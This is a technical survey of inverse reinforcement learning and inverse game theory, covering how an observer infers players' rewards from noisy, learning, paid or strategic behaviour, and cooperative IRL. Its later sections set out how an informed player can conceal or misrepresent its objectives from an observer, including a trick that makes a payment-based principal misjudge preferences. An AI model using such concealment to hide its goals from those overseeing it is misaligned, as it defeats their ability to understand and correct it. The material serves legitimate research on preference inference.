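The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the player wants for itself, and λᵢ is its level of altruism. A selfish player has λᵢ = 0. In a two-player game, a player with λᵢ = 1 cares as much about its partner's intrinsic reward as about its own, and a player with a negative λᵢ will give up some of its own intrinsic reward to reduce its partner's. The game is zero-sum if every λᵢ is −1 and fully cooperative if every λᵢ is n − 1.

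Observing one group leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the altruism levels are known. Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem covers n + 1 players observed in different groups of n, with each player in at least two groups, such as three chefs who work in pairs. If each player's two groups satisfy the two-opponent rank condition, the observer can identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

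These rewards are linearly separable, and part of each player's reward depends on what its partners do. Extra groups can identify that part because it is λᵢ times the partners' intrinsic rewards, and the partners' behaviour provides evidence about those rewards.

The theorem assumes that the players are at a QRE with a known noise level, that they know one another's intrinsic rewards, and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. The partners' intrinsic rewards must also depend on what happens in the game, because otherwise the altruism level has no effect on behaviour.

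For practical use, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose a Bayesian method called PORP. It first infers which policies each group is likely following, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are close to noisy best responses, without requiring an exact QRE. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The total amount of data was the same whether it came from one pair of chefs or all three. In the table, 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

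| Method | Pairs observed | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PORP** | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| **PORP** | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| **MAMQL** | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The last column comes from a transfer test. Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred intrinsic rewards and a new altruism level, from very hostile to very kind. They compared the remaining chef's value with what it would have been if the AI had known the true rewards. With PORP and three pairs, the AI behaved almost as intended at every level. With MAMQL's rewards, making the AI more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes did harm.

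Most of PORP's advantage comes from the additional pairs, since with one pair it estimated altruism hardly better than MAMQL. Additional groups do not always help this much. In randomly generated three-player games, a second Bayesian method had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. This method assumes that players are at an exact QRE, which was true in those games.

### When players do not follow the noise model

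Assuming QRE means attributing every difference in how often actions are chosen to a difference in payoff, so a person who picks heads out of habit appears to earn more from heads. Villin and Dimitrakakis call QRE play a strong assumption, and they designed PORP partly to avoid it. But the demonstrations in their experiments came from simulated players at a QRE, as did the data in the tests by Liao and colleagues and by Virk and colleagues. These experiments show that the methods work when the noise model is correct, but not how they perform when it is wrong.

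Even a small departure can matter. Suppose that Row's noise level in the heads-or-tails game is 1, but Column, who pays closer attention, has a noise level of 0.5. Row then plays heads 41.4% of the time and Column 27.5%. An observer who assumes that both have a noise level of 1 infers that Row gains 6.5 from matching on heads and 3.0 from matching on tails. The true gains are 4 and 2, so the inferred ratio is nearly right, but the sizes are about 50% to 60% too large. The observer couldn't detect this error from the two frequencies, because the inferred payoffs fit them perfectly.

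People's noise levels may also change with experience. In the laboratory results on asymmetric matching games, subjects who played once favoured the large prize far more than those who played 50 rounds, so an observer who used one noise level for both groups would infer different payoffs even though the payoff tables were identical. Goeree and colleagues needed risk aversion as well as noise to explain the choices in Ochs's games, and an observer who ignored risk aversion would attribute the effects of caution to the rewards. Players who are still learning may approach a QRE only over time, so their early choices may not satisfy its equations.

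## Inferring rewards from players who are still learning

Players who are still learning may not be at any equilibrium, even a noisy one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of five people bid against one another in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes. The bidders changed their bids more and more often as time went on, even under a payment rule that made it best to bid one's true valuation. Under the other rule, only 13% of the auctions had bids that could fit the kind of equilibrium analysts usually assume under any set of valuations.

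An observer can assume only that each player has low regret compared with its best fixed action. This holds for players at a Nash equilibrium and for many who are still learning.

### Valuations that fit the bids

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, developed this approach for the auctions in which search engines sell advertising slots. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks its ad, and each click is worth v to it. The observer is missing only v. It sees every bid and knows the auction's rules, so it can work out how many clicks the advertiser would have received with any other bid, and what they would have cost.

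Let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks per round the advertiser would have received by bidding b every time, and ΔC(b) the extra cost, with the rivals' bids unchanged. The advertiser's regret is at most ε per round if

v ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every bid b

Nekipelov and colleagues define the rationalizable set as all pairs (v, ε) that meet these conditions. The set gives the regret that each valuation would imply, so the observer doesn't have to fix ε in advance.

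Suppose an advertiser has one rival. Each hour, the higher bidder gets the top slot, which brings 10 clicks, and pays the other's bid for each click. The lower bidder gets a slot that brings 5 clicks for free. Over ten hours, the rival bids $1 in five of them and $3 in the other five. The advertiser bids $2 in eight of them, but tries $0.50 once when the rival bids $1 and $4 once when the rival bids $3.

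| | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Bids as observed** | 7.5 | $7 |
| **Always $0.50** | 5 | $0 |
| **Always $2** | 7.5 | $5 |
| **Always $4** | 10 | $20 |

Comparing the observed bids with each alternative gives three conditions:

5v ≤ 7.5v − 7 + ε (always $0.50)
7.5v − 5 ≤ 7.5v − 7 + ε (always $2)
10v − 20 ≤ 7.5v − 7 + ε (always $4)

The comparison with $2 requires ε to be at least 2, because the two experiments cost the advertiser an average of $2 an hour whatever a click is worth. No valuation is therefore consistent with zero regret. If ε is 2, the other conditions put v between $2 and $6. If ε is 3, the range widens to between $1.60 and $6.40.

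The range is wide because the rival used only two bids. When rivals bid many different amounts, the advertiser can choose to get slightly more clicks at a slightly higher price, so its bids reveal more. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that, as the number of sampled auctions grows, the estimated set approaches the true one almost as fast as estimates that assume equilibrium approach the true values.

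To get one number for each ad, they choose the valuation at which regret is the smallest share of the profit from the best fixed bid. In the example, this gives $6, the top of the range, because a loss of $2 is 5% of the best possible profit if a click is worth $6, but 20% if it is worth $2. The rule therefore tends to give high valuations when the data are consistent with a wide range.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. For about 30% of the ads, some valuation implied almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best profit, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. On average, advertisers seemed to bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. The researchers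 couldn't check this figure because nobody outside the companies knew the true valuations, and the rule for picking one valuation may have affected it.

### A test with known valuations

Nisan and Noti could check the method because they had assigned the valuations themselves, giving each of their 120 participants a random one between 21 and 45 coins per click. To estimate a participant's valuation, they ignored the first half of the session as practice, calculated the participant's regret in the second half for every possible valuation from 1 to 60, and picked the one with the least regret.

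Under the payment rule that rewards truthful bidding, the method's error was 23.4%, the same as from averaging each person's bids. Under the rule that search engines commonly use, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% for a method that assumes each bidder responds optimally to the distribution of rival bids and 30.6% for one that assumes a particular equilibrium. Only the difference from the equilibrium-based method was statistically significant. Assuming less about the bidders therefore did not make the estimates less accurate.

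But even the assumption of low regret failed for some bidders. Those with the highest valuation lost less than 6% of the profit they could have made with the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The low-valuation bidders bid too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that playing well frustrated them because it meant taking the worst slots. The valuations were assigned at random, so the participants' personalities or education can't explain the gap.

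The method attributed this overbidding to a higher valuation. Under the search engines' rule, it overestimated the lowest valuation by 37% on average, and the equilibrium methods also did badly on these bidders. Nisan and Noti found that a weighted average of all possible valuations, with more weight on those that imply less regret, was more accurate than picking the single best one. They later developed this into a separate method called quantal regret.

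### What one learner's choices reveal

In the auction, the observer knew everything about the payoffs except one number. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer without such knowledge. A single learner, with no opponent, finds out its rewards by acting. The observer sees only the actions and guesses a reward function in every round.

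If the learner is no-regret, the observer can find a best action with a very simple rule: guess that the learner's last action has a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. Acting on this guess means copying the learner one round late. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copier's total shortfall over T rounds is at most

1 + Σₜ [ maxₐ R(a) − R(aₜ) ], summed over the learner's first T − 1 actions

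The sum is at most the learner's regret, and the extra 1 accounts for the first round, when the observer has nothing to copy. The observer's average shortfall therefore goes to zero as the learner's does.

Recovering the whole reward function is impossible in general. Suppose the learner always takes action 1. It has no regret if action 1 has a reward of 1 and the others 0, and none if all actions are equally good. The observer sees the same actions in both cases, so in at least one of them its average error is at least half the distance between the two reward functions, however long it watches.

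A learner who tries every action once and then repeats the best one has low regret, and its behaviour reveals only which action is best. The problem is therefore not limited to players who always do the same thing, who arguably aren't learning. Trying each action once is enough because rewards in this setting are not random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to random rewards, which would force a learner to explore for longer.

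An observer can infer more from a learner that stays noisy. In the other model, the learner follows the maximum entropy rule using its current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and treats the frequencies as if they came from a noisy agent that knew the rewards from the start.

For example, suppose one of two actions is better by 1 and the noise level α is 1. A learner who chooses at random for 100 rounds and then knows the rewards will pick the better action 73% of the time afterward. The observer would infer a difference of about 0.89 on average after 1,000 rounds and about 0.99 after 10,000, because the random choices make up a smaller share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero if the observer knows α and the sum of the rewards. Rare actions slow the inference,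 as they do in other methods based on noisy choice.

This learner never becomes no-regret. Because it picks the worse action 27% of the time forever, the observer can measure how much worse that action is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also give a version of the copying result for problems with several states, but it fails if mistakes are permanent. For example, the first move might be a choice between two doors, one of which leads to a room with no rewards and no exit. The learner may happen to choose correctly, but a copier has to choose before seeing what the learner does, and half the time it ends up in that room. Copying one round late can also fail against an opponent. If Column alternates between heads and tails and Row learns to match, a copier that plays Row's previous move will be wrong every time.

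### Paying players to reveal their rewards

An observer who can change the game can probe players' rewards instead of waiting for players to reveal them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who sees what the players do and can pay them for taking particular actions, but knows only that their rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Raising the payment for an unpopular action until the player switches to it doesn't reveal a no-regret learner's rewards. Such learners respond to the whole history of payments, so they may switch long after the payment has become high enough. A player who has so far done much better than any fixed action would have could also behave arbitrarily for a long time and still have no regret.

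For one player with m actions, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts by offering a payment of 1 for every action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the player chose and raises the others, so that the payments always add up to m. With two actions and a step size of 0.1, if the player chooses A in the first round, the payments become 0.95 for A and 1.05 for B. The principal then averages the payments over all rounds. If the average payment for A is 0.6 higher than for B, A must be worth 0.6 less to the player than B.

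In effect, the principal and the player are playing a zero-sum game over the player's total reward, payments included. The principal's only optimal strategy is to make every action equally attractive. If A is worth 0.6 more than B, the principal pays 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B. The principal's rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, and when two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The principal can follow the rule without knowing the rewards, because the effect of changing a payment on the total depends only on how often the player takes that action.

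If the player's regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the principal can learn the reward differences to within ε in a number of rounds of the order of

(m³ + C²m²) / ε²

so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as long.

With several players, each player's rewards depend on what the others do. The principal therefore studies one player at a time while holding the others to a chosen combination of actions. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them 2 for obeying, which is more than any possible difference in rewards. It gives the player under study a special signal and runs the one-player algorithm on that player. The principal repeats this for every combination of the others' actions and for every player. The theorem assumes that players have low regret under each signal separately, so past success under one signal cannot offset poor play under another.

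The principal learns how much better or worse each of a player's actions is than the alternatives, for everything the other players might do. In Chicken, it would learn, up to a change of scale, that going straight is 1 better than swerving when the other driver swerves, and 9 worse when the other driver goes straight. A single observed equilibrium revealed only the sign of one of these comparisons. As in the Stag Hunt, the principal still cannot detect a bonus that depends only on the other players' actions.

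Gaining this knowledge takes many rounds and large payments. The bound on the number of rounds includes the cube of M, the number of joint actions. With 20 players and two actions each, that cube is about 10¹⁸. A better algorithm could reduce this, but Zhang and colleagues prove that any method for n players needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to nM, because the payoff tables are that large and each round reveals little. In every round, each player who obeys a signal receives a payment of twice the largest reward the game could give. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in some games the total payment must grow with the number of rounds, whatever the method.

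A moderator can infer payoffs from recommendations alone if players respond to them in a simpler way. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) does this with non-binding recommendations, identifying the payoffs up to changes that don't affect behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues, the players in that work respond to each recommendation as if only the current round mattered, whereas the players in their own work can follow any no-regret rule.

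### Learning from a follower's mistakes

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. For example, a park authority chooses where to send its patrols, and poachers decide where to hunt. The leader can study the follower by changing its own strategy, without paying anyone.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, assume that the follower chooses noisily, by the same formula as in quantal response equilibrium, and that the leader knows the noise level α. Let V(i, j) be the follower's payoff when the leader takes action i and the follower takes action j. If the follower responds to i by choosing j and k with probabilities y(j) and y(k), then

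V(i, j) − V(i, k) = α log( y(j) / y(k) )

A leader with m actions can therefore learn every payoff difference by committing to each of its actions once, however many actions the follower has, provided that it can see the follower's probabilities. If it sees only one choice at a time, the number of rounds it needs is of the order of

m log(mn/δ) / (ρ ε²)

Here n is the number of the follower's actions, δ is the chance of failure, ρ is the probability of the follower's least likely action, and αε is the allowed payoff error.

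A perfectly rational follower reveals much less, because each response shows only which action is best. Wu and colleagues note that the number of observations existing methods need for such followers can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Some payoffs can't be inferred from a rational follower's behaviour at all, as in their example below, which lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower takes action 1 | Follower takes action 2 |
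|---|---|---|
| **Leader takes action 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader takes action 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A rational follower always takes action 2, so the leader's best reply is its own action 2, and the leader never learns how close the follower came to choosing action 1. Experiments with people have put α between 1/16 and 1/4 for payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 1/8, the follower takes action 1 about 31% of the time, from which the leader can infer that the follower's payoffs for the two actions differ by only 0.1. The leader also has good reason to switch to its own action 1, which would earn it about 32 per round on average, while its action 2 would lose about 30.

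As with other noisy players, a nearly rational follower is hard to learn from because it rarely takes its worse actions. Wu and colleagues therefore change the leader's strategy whenever the follower almost always gives the same response. This helped in simulations, though less as the followers became more rational. All the simulated followers chose actions according to the assumed noise formula.

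### When observations contradict one another

Sometimes the players are close to equilibrium, but the data contain measurement errors or small mistakes, and no reward function makes every observation an equilibrium. An observer then needs a measure of how badly each candidate fits. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, add up what every player could have gained by deviating alone, and average this over the N observations:

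loss(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [ Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢʲ, sʲ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂ʲ, sʲ; θ) ]

In observation j, x̂ʲ is what the players did and sʲ describes the conditions, such as the level of demand. Uᵢ is player i's payoff, and θ contains its unknown parameters. The loss is zero exactly when every observation is a Nash equilibrium. For a single observation, the loss is the same sum of gains that Goktas and colleagues minimise.

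Regret compares a player's actions with one fixed alternative for the whole period. This loss allows a different alternative in every observation, so it is better suited to players who already know how to respond to current conditions than to players who are still learning.

If payoffs are linear in θ, the loss is a sum of maxima of linear functions and is therefore convex, so an algorithm can minimise it without getting stuck at a merely local minimum. Each step only requires computing each player's best response to the others' observed actions, which is much easier than computing an equilibrium. As in other methods, a constraint such as making the parameters sum to 1 excludes the all-zero solution.

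The usual alternative, called an inverse variational inequality, uses only the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action. Suppose a firm can produce between 0 and 4 units, and x units earn it a profit of 4x − x². Its best output is 2, but its recorded output is 1, so it would gain 1 by switching. At an output of 1, its profit is rising by 2 per unit, and extending that slope in a straight line to 4 units gives an estimated gain of 6. Noisy data make such false gains common. Fitting with this method can then favor parameters under which profits hardly depend on output, because they reduce the measured error even though they predict badly.

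Feik and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

(μ − L/2) · d² ≤ loss ≤ slope-based loss

where d is the distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium that θ predicts. The number μ measures how strongly the players' incentives push them back towards equilibrium, and L limits how sharply each player's payoff curves as its own action changes. If μ is greater than L/2, a small loss guarantees accurate predictions. Otherwise the lower bound says nothing.

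They compared the two methods on a simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Twenty firms sold in up to seven markets each, with different costs and limits on output. In each of 50 random games, they computed the equilibrium under 20 sets of demand conditions, added noise to the quantities, and inferred the firms' profit functions from the noisy quantities. They then tested how well the inferred functions predicted the equilibria under 50 new sets of conditions.

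Without noise, both methods predicted almost perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the observed quantities, the slope method's errors rose sharply, while those of the suboptimality loss grew slowly. With a lot of noise, extra data made the slope method worse. The suboptimality loss also recovered the parameters more accurately at these noise levels.

The noise in this experiment was random and unrelated to what the firms wanted. Real mistakes can be systematic, like those of the low-valuation bidders who kept bidding too much, and averaging over more observations would not remove them.

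### When players know they are being studied

All these methods assume that players follow the same rule whether or not someone is trying to infer their rewards, but a player who expects the observer to use the results has a reason to follow a different one.

Suppose a click is worth $4 to the advertiser in the auction example, and the seller plans to set a minimum price based on its estimate of that value. If the advertiser bids $0.50 every hour, it earns $20 an hour instead of the $25 it would get by always bidding $2. These bids would have zero regret for an advertiser whose clicks are worth $2 or less, so the seller can't tell from them that the advertiser is underbidding. If the seller then sets a minimum price of $2 instead of $3, the advertiser saves $5 an hour on the lower slot's clicks for as long as the auction runs, which could easily cover the cost of a short period of underbidding.

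If players keep their regret low, they can't mislead the observer by much. Zhang and colleagues show that a player whose regret over T rounds may be as high as C√T can act on false rewards without detection, as long as these differ from the true ones by no more than C/(2√T). When C is 1 and T is 10,000, the limit is 0.005. But a player who wants to hide its rewards need not keep its regret low.

In Zhang and colleagues' one-player algorithm, a player can hide its rewards and lose almost nothing. If A is worth 0.6 more than B to the player, we can write its rewards as 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. When the player learns honestly, the payments end up at 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, so either action gives it a total of 1 per round. If it instead alternates between A and B from the start, both payments stay close to 1. Its total is then about 1.3 when it plays A and 0.7 when it plays B, which still averages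 about 1, and the principal wrongly concludes that the player is indifferent between them.

This player has an external regret of about 0.3 per round, because always choosing A at those payments would have earned 1.3. The algorithm's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this player. But if the player always chose A, the payment for A would fall to zero, leaving the player with 0.3 per round. The player has no policy regret, because that measure accounts for the change in payments.

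## Inferring rewards from an opponent who conceals them

An advertiser who underbids to keep a future minimum price low gives up some profit now to hide how much the ads are worth to it. Anyone trying to infer such a player's rewards has to rely on behaviour that the player chose partly to influence what observers conclude.

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem for repeated zero-sum games in which only one player knows the payoffs. Researchers now also study agents that hide their objectives specifically from IRL.

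### A thief who visits the wrong building

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents Aumann and Maschler's standard example as two payoff tables, which fit the following story. A thief wants something from either a museum or a gallery, and only the thief knows which. Each night the thief visits one building and a guard watches one. The thief gets 1 for visiting the wanted building while the guard is at the other, and 0 otherwise. The guard loses whatever the thief gets. Afterwards each knows where the other went, but the guard never finds out the payoff. Both care about their average payoff over a very long time.

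Suppose the guard initially thinks the thief is equally likely to want either building. If there were only one night, the thief would go straight to the wanted building and get 1/2 on average. In the repeated game, this reveals which building the thief wants, so from then on the guard watches it and the thief gets nothing.

The thief does better by tossing a coin every night. The chance of visiting the wanted building is then 1/2, and so is the chance that the guard is elsewhere, so the thief averages 1/4 forever. No strategy does better in the long run. The guard learns nothing from any number of visits. (An observer can also learn nothing from a player with no secret to protect, but this thief is hiding one.)

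The non-revealing value, u(p), is the most the informed player can guarantee while behaving the same way whatever the truth is. Here p is the guard's probability that the thief wants the museum. Averaging the two payoff tables gives

| | Guard watches museum | Guard watches gallery |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief visits museum** | 0 | p |
| **Thief visits gallery** | 1 − p | 0 |

The thief's best policy in this table is to visit the museum with probability 1 − p, which earns u(p) = p(1 − p) wherever the guard goes. If the guard is 80% sure that the thief wants the museum, the thief goes there on only 20% of nights, even if the guard is right. From these visits, maximum entropy IRL with α = 1 would infer that the thief prefers the gallery by log 4 ≈ 1.39.

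### How much to give away

Hiding everything is not always best. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player picks a row and the observer picks a column. The two states, A and B, are equally likely. The table gives the informed player's payoff in state A, then in state B.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |

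If the informed player reveals nothing, the observer can always play Right, where the payoffs average zero. If the informed player reveals everything, the observer plays Middle in state A and Left in state B, and the payoff is zero again.

The best strategy lies in between. The informed player picks a row at the start and keeps to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. An observer who sees Top believes the state is A with probability 3/4. At that belief, Top earns 3 on average against Left and 1 against Middle or Right. The same holds for Bottom with the states swapped, so the informed player guarantees 1 per round. The probability the observer assigns to state A stays at 3/4 or 1/4 however long the game lasts.

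By mixing its actions differently in different states, an informed player can move the observer's belief from p to any set of new beliefs that average p. If belief p_s arises with probability λ_s, and the player reveals nothing more afterwards, it earns

Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), where Σ_s λ_s p_s = p

The largest such sum is the concave envelope of u at p, written cav u(p). On a graph, it is the height of a string stretched tightly over the curve of u. Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the value of the long game, so the shape of u determines how much the informed player should reveal:

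- In the thief's game, p(1 − p) is already concave. The string lies on the curve, and the thief reveals nothing.
- In the second game, u(p) is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, with peaks of 1 at 1/4 and 3/4. The string runs flat between the peaks, and the informed player moves the belief to one of them.
- If u is convex, the string runs straight from p = 0 to p = 1, and the informed player reveals everything.

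The proof relies on the fact that the informed player reveals information by using it. In any round, the expected size of the change in the observer's belief equals the average amount by which the informed player's behaviour depends on the state. Because the belief must stay between 0 and 1 and doesn't drift on average, it can't keep moving substantially forever, so any advantage over cav u(p) fades. In the thief's game, that advantage is at most 1/√T per night over T nights, so the thief can average no more than 0.35 over 100 nights and 0.26 over 10,000.

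When only long-run behaviour counts, the player can also do all its revealing at the start. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) proves this for any payoff that a finite number of moves cannot affect. The proof does not cover discounted rewards, which most IRL methods assume.

Timing matters more in a game with a known end. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) analyses a pursuit game in which one player tries to get closer than the other to a target that only it knows. This player may at first move as if it knew only the probability of each possible target, and head for the true one later. An observer who stopped watching before then would have no evidence about the target.

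### Defending without knowing what the opponent wants

To update a belief with Bayes' rule, the guard has to know how likely each kind of thief was to make the observed visit. That depends on the thief's strategy, which a real guard doesn't know. Renault describes a strategy for the guard that doesn't require knowing the thief's strategy. Kohlberg proved it optimal in 1975.

In the thief's game, with the buildings equally likely at the start, the guard keeps two tallies, the average payoff so far if the thief wants the museum and the average if the thief wants the gallery. Both depend only on where the two players went. The guard tries to keep both at or below 1/4, and watches each building with a probability proportional to its tally's excess over 1/4. If the tallies are 0.35 for the museum and 0.30 for the gallery, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, so the guard watches the museum with probability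 2/3. After T nights, the expected excess in either tally is at most 2/√T, whatever the thief does.

This guard achieves the best possible long-run result without ever estimating what the thief wants.

### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) applies this theory to Markov games. Its motivating example is a defender protecting a computer network from an attacker who might want to steal payment details or disrupt physical equipment. Logs of past attacks are a poor guide because the next attacker may want something else, so the defender has to learn the attacker's goal during the attack.

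They model this as a zero-sum Markov game with a discount factor. Both players see the state and each other's past actions. The attacker's reward also depends on an intent θ, which only the attacker knows, and neither player sees the rewards during the game. If b(θ) is the defender's probability for each intent, and π_A is the attacker's policy, then after action a in state s the belief becomes

b′(θ) = π_A(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_A(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

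The belief acts as part of the state. The value of the game satisfies

v(s, b) = max over π_A of min over π_D of E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ v(s′, b′) ],

where d is the defender's action and π_D its policy. The attacker's policy appears twice, once in the immediate reward and once in the new belief b′. A policy that depends strongly on θ raises the first term and usually lowers the second.

The defender can't use this formula during play, for the same reason that the guard couldn't use Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore give it a second one, based on an artificial game in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus ζ(θ) for that choice:

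w(s, ζ) = min over π_D and ξ of max over a and θ of E[ ζ(θ) + R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ( w(s′, ξ) − ξ(θ) ) ]

Here ξ is the list of bonuses for the next step. The defender plans a separate list for every combination of attacker action and next state, then switches to the list for the action and state that occur. These lists serve the same purpose as the guard's tallies. With the right initial bonuses, the resulting policy is also optimal in the real game.

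Repeating either calculation brings the estimates closer to the solution, because both updates are contractions. Beliefs and bonuses can take infinitely many values, so the researchers' algorithm stores the solution at a finite number of points, solving a linear program at each point and interpolating between them.

### What a two-night patrol shows

The appendix to *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a variant of the thief's game that lasts two nights. The thief gets θ from the museum or 1 − θ from the gallery, and half as much if the guard is there. An old log correctly recorded θ as 1/3, but the thief's preference has since changed to 2/3. A guard who trusts the log watches the gallery both nights, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum each night.

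The paper compares this with a guard who tosses a coin on the first night, sees the thief at the museum and watches the museum on the second. The thief then gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. This is not an equilibrium, because the thief could do better with a feint. Visiting the gallery first earns only 1/4, but it sends the guard to the gallery on the second night, when the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12.

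Suppose the guard considers θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3 equally likely. At equilibrium, both players choose at random on the first night. On the second night, the thief goes to the preferred building, and the guard has a 7/8 probability of watching the building the thief visited on the first. The thief then earns 7/8 in total, whether by going straight for the preferred building or by feinting first.

The first visit gives the guard no information, but the guard still has to respond to it. If the guard ignored it and tossed a coin again, the thief could go to the preferred building on both nights and get 1.

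| Guard | Thief's total over two nights |
|---|---|
| **Trusts the outdated log** | 1.33 |
| **Tosses a coin both nights** | 1.00 |
| **Plays the equilibrium** | 0.875 |
| **Knows the thief's preference** | 0.67 |

Almost three-quarters of the improvement from the first row to the third comes from discarding the wrong log, and the rest from responding to the thief.

### The security experiment

The same question applies to the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on random networks with 6 to 10 nodes, where each node is a condition the attacker may want to bring about, such as control of a machine. The attacker chooses which exploits to try while the defender chooses which to block, and an unblocked exploit succeeds with probability 0.8. The largest networks had 64 states and 676 actions for each player. The attacker had one of ten intents. The researchers simulated 20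 networks of each size, running each for as many steps as it had nodes.

The attacker earned less on average against the adaptive defender than against one that played a Nash equilibrium for an intent inferred from earlier attacks. But the inferred intent was generally wrong, so the result shows that adapting works better than confidently defending the wrong target. A comparison with a defender that protected against all ten intents without adapting would have better tested how much learning during the attack contributes.

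Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by saying the attacker "can only deceive for so long", since it must eventually pursue its real objective. This is reasonable for an attack that ends when the attacker reaches a particular machine, but not for every zero-sum game. Aumann and Maschler's thief profits every night without ever having to reveal anything.

### When the informed player wants to be understood

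*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies the opposite case. A human knows the reward parameter θ and a robot doesn't, but both receive the human's reward. The human therefore benefits when the robot learns θ, and may give up some immediate reward to teach the robot.

In their example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

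Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, act on the average of 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and the mixed choices are worth 51 in total. The human therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Standard IRL assumes the demonstrator acts alone, so it would infer that θ is exactly 0.5 when it could be anywhere in that range.

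Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in the zero-sum case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it reduces to a one-agent problem with a partly hidden state, which consists of the ordinary state and θ. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. It can compute that belief because the two players have agreed on their policies beforehand, which opponents would not do.

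They also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid, with the robot inferring rewards by maximum entropy IRL. A demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went to the best spot and stayed there. A teaching demonstrator chose a path by maximising

(reward along the path) − η · (distance from the target features)²

The target features are the averages that the robot would expect from someone with the true rewards, and η sets how much teaching matters. This demonstrator visited both good spots. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot inferred rewards more accurately and performed better with teaching. The demonstrators were programs that knew the robot's algorithm, which human teachers may not know.

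A robot that misjudges whether a human is teaching it can perform badly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two such mistakes in games with shared rewards. It proves that the human and robot always do better when the robot takes a teaching human's behaviour literally than when it looks for lessons in the behaviour of a human who isn't teaching. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the pair can learn as well as possible when the human's actions serve purely as a code, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them wrongly.

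### One visit, three interpretations

We can turn the two-night patrol into a cooperative game by replacing the guard with an assistant who shares the rewards. The player gets the full reward when the assistant is at the same building and half otherwise. Suppose the assistant chooses at random on the first night, then on the second night goes wherever the player went on the first. A player who prefers the museum gets 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 by going there first, but at most 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 by starting at the gallery.

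| Observer | First visit by a player who prefers the museum | What a first visit to the museum indicates |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant with shared rewards** | Museum | Prefers the museum |
| **Guard who takes visits at face value** | Gallery | Prefers the gallery |
| **Guard who plays the equilibrium** | Either, with equal probability | Nothing |

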